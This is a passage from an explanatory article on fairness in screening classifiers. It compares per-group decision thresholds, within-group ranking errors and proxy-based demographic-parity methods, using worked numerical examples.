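One remedy is to forbid cherry-picking by requiring a model to accept people within each group strictly in order of their chances. This works, but it may harm other people. In the college example, the college could then reach a precision of 0.70 only by admitting 100 women or changing who counts as admissible, and a college that wants few students would admit none. In Baumann's example, the smaller group's precision could no longer fall below 60%. The bank would have to raise the disadvantaged group's threshold from 0.37 to about 0.44, so some people in that group would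 lose their loans to protect the best borrowers in the other group. In the example with 400 applicants, a firm that had to satisfy equalized odds could only hire everyone or no one.

Favier and Calders recommend that organisations train a model to predict people's chances as accurately as possible, then choose a threshold for each group as a separate and visible policy, rather than treat fairness as something to optimise. Goethals and colleagues agree, unless bias has changed how people rank within a group, as with the undervalued master's degrees in the second hiring dataset.

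Group thresholds still depend on the quality of the scores. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (2023) estimates how likely people are to be treated unfairly relative to others in their own group. The probability was above 30% for people who were not US citizens, but almost zero for people born in the United States. It was also higher when classifiers used more score levels, at below 5% with up to 10 levels and above 12% with 40. A threshold that follows such scores exactly can still pass over the better candidate. Using fewer levels reduces this risk but gives more people the same score.

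Group thresholds also require the organisation to know each person's group when it makes the decision. Without that information, even demographic parity can lead to cherry-picking. In Menon and Williamson's solution, the model accepts a person whose chance of a favourable label exceeds

c + λ(g − k)

where g is the probability, judging by the other features, that the person belongs to group 1, and c, λ and k are constants. Suppose c and k are 0.5, λ is 0.4, and a person's sex adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the rest of the record. A woman with a 55% chance whose record looks like a man's, with g at 0.8, faces a threshold of 0.62 and is rejected. Another woman with a 45% chance and g at 0.1 faces a threshold of 0.34 and is accepted. The guarantee for demographic parity therefore doesn't protect people who are unusual for their group.

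Wilms and Heitz saw something similar on the Adult dataset with an algorithm that traded accuracy against the parity gap without access to people's sex. It learned roughly the right threshold for each sex, but the threshold was blurred, so it accepted some people and rejected others of the same sex with higher predicted chances. Some of this blurring also occurred when the algorithm optimised only accuracy, so the fairness penalty can't explain all of it.

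The law may still rule out explicit group thresholds, since they treat two otherwise identical people differently because of a sensitive attribute. Wilms and Heitz ask whether a model that learns such thresholds from other features should also count as discriminatory. Goethals and colleagues accept that where explicit thresholds are unlawful, or the group is unknown, a method that changes the data or the training may be the better choice even if it ranks people worse. An organisation in that position could keep the untreated model's scores for comparison. If it may hold the attribute for audits, it could then check whose rank has changed within each group and whether it can justify the changes.
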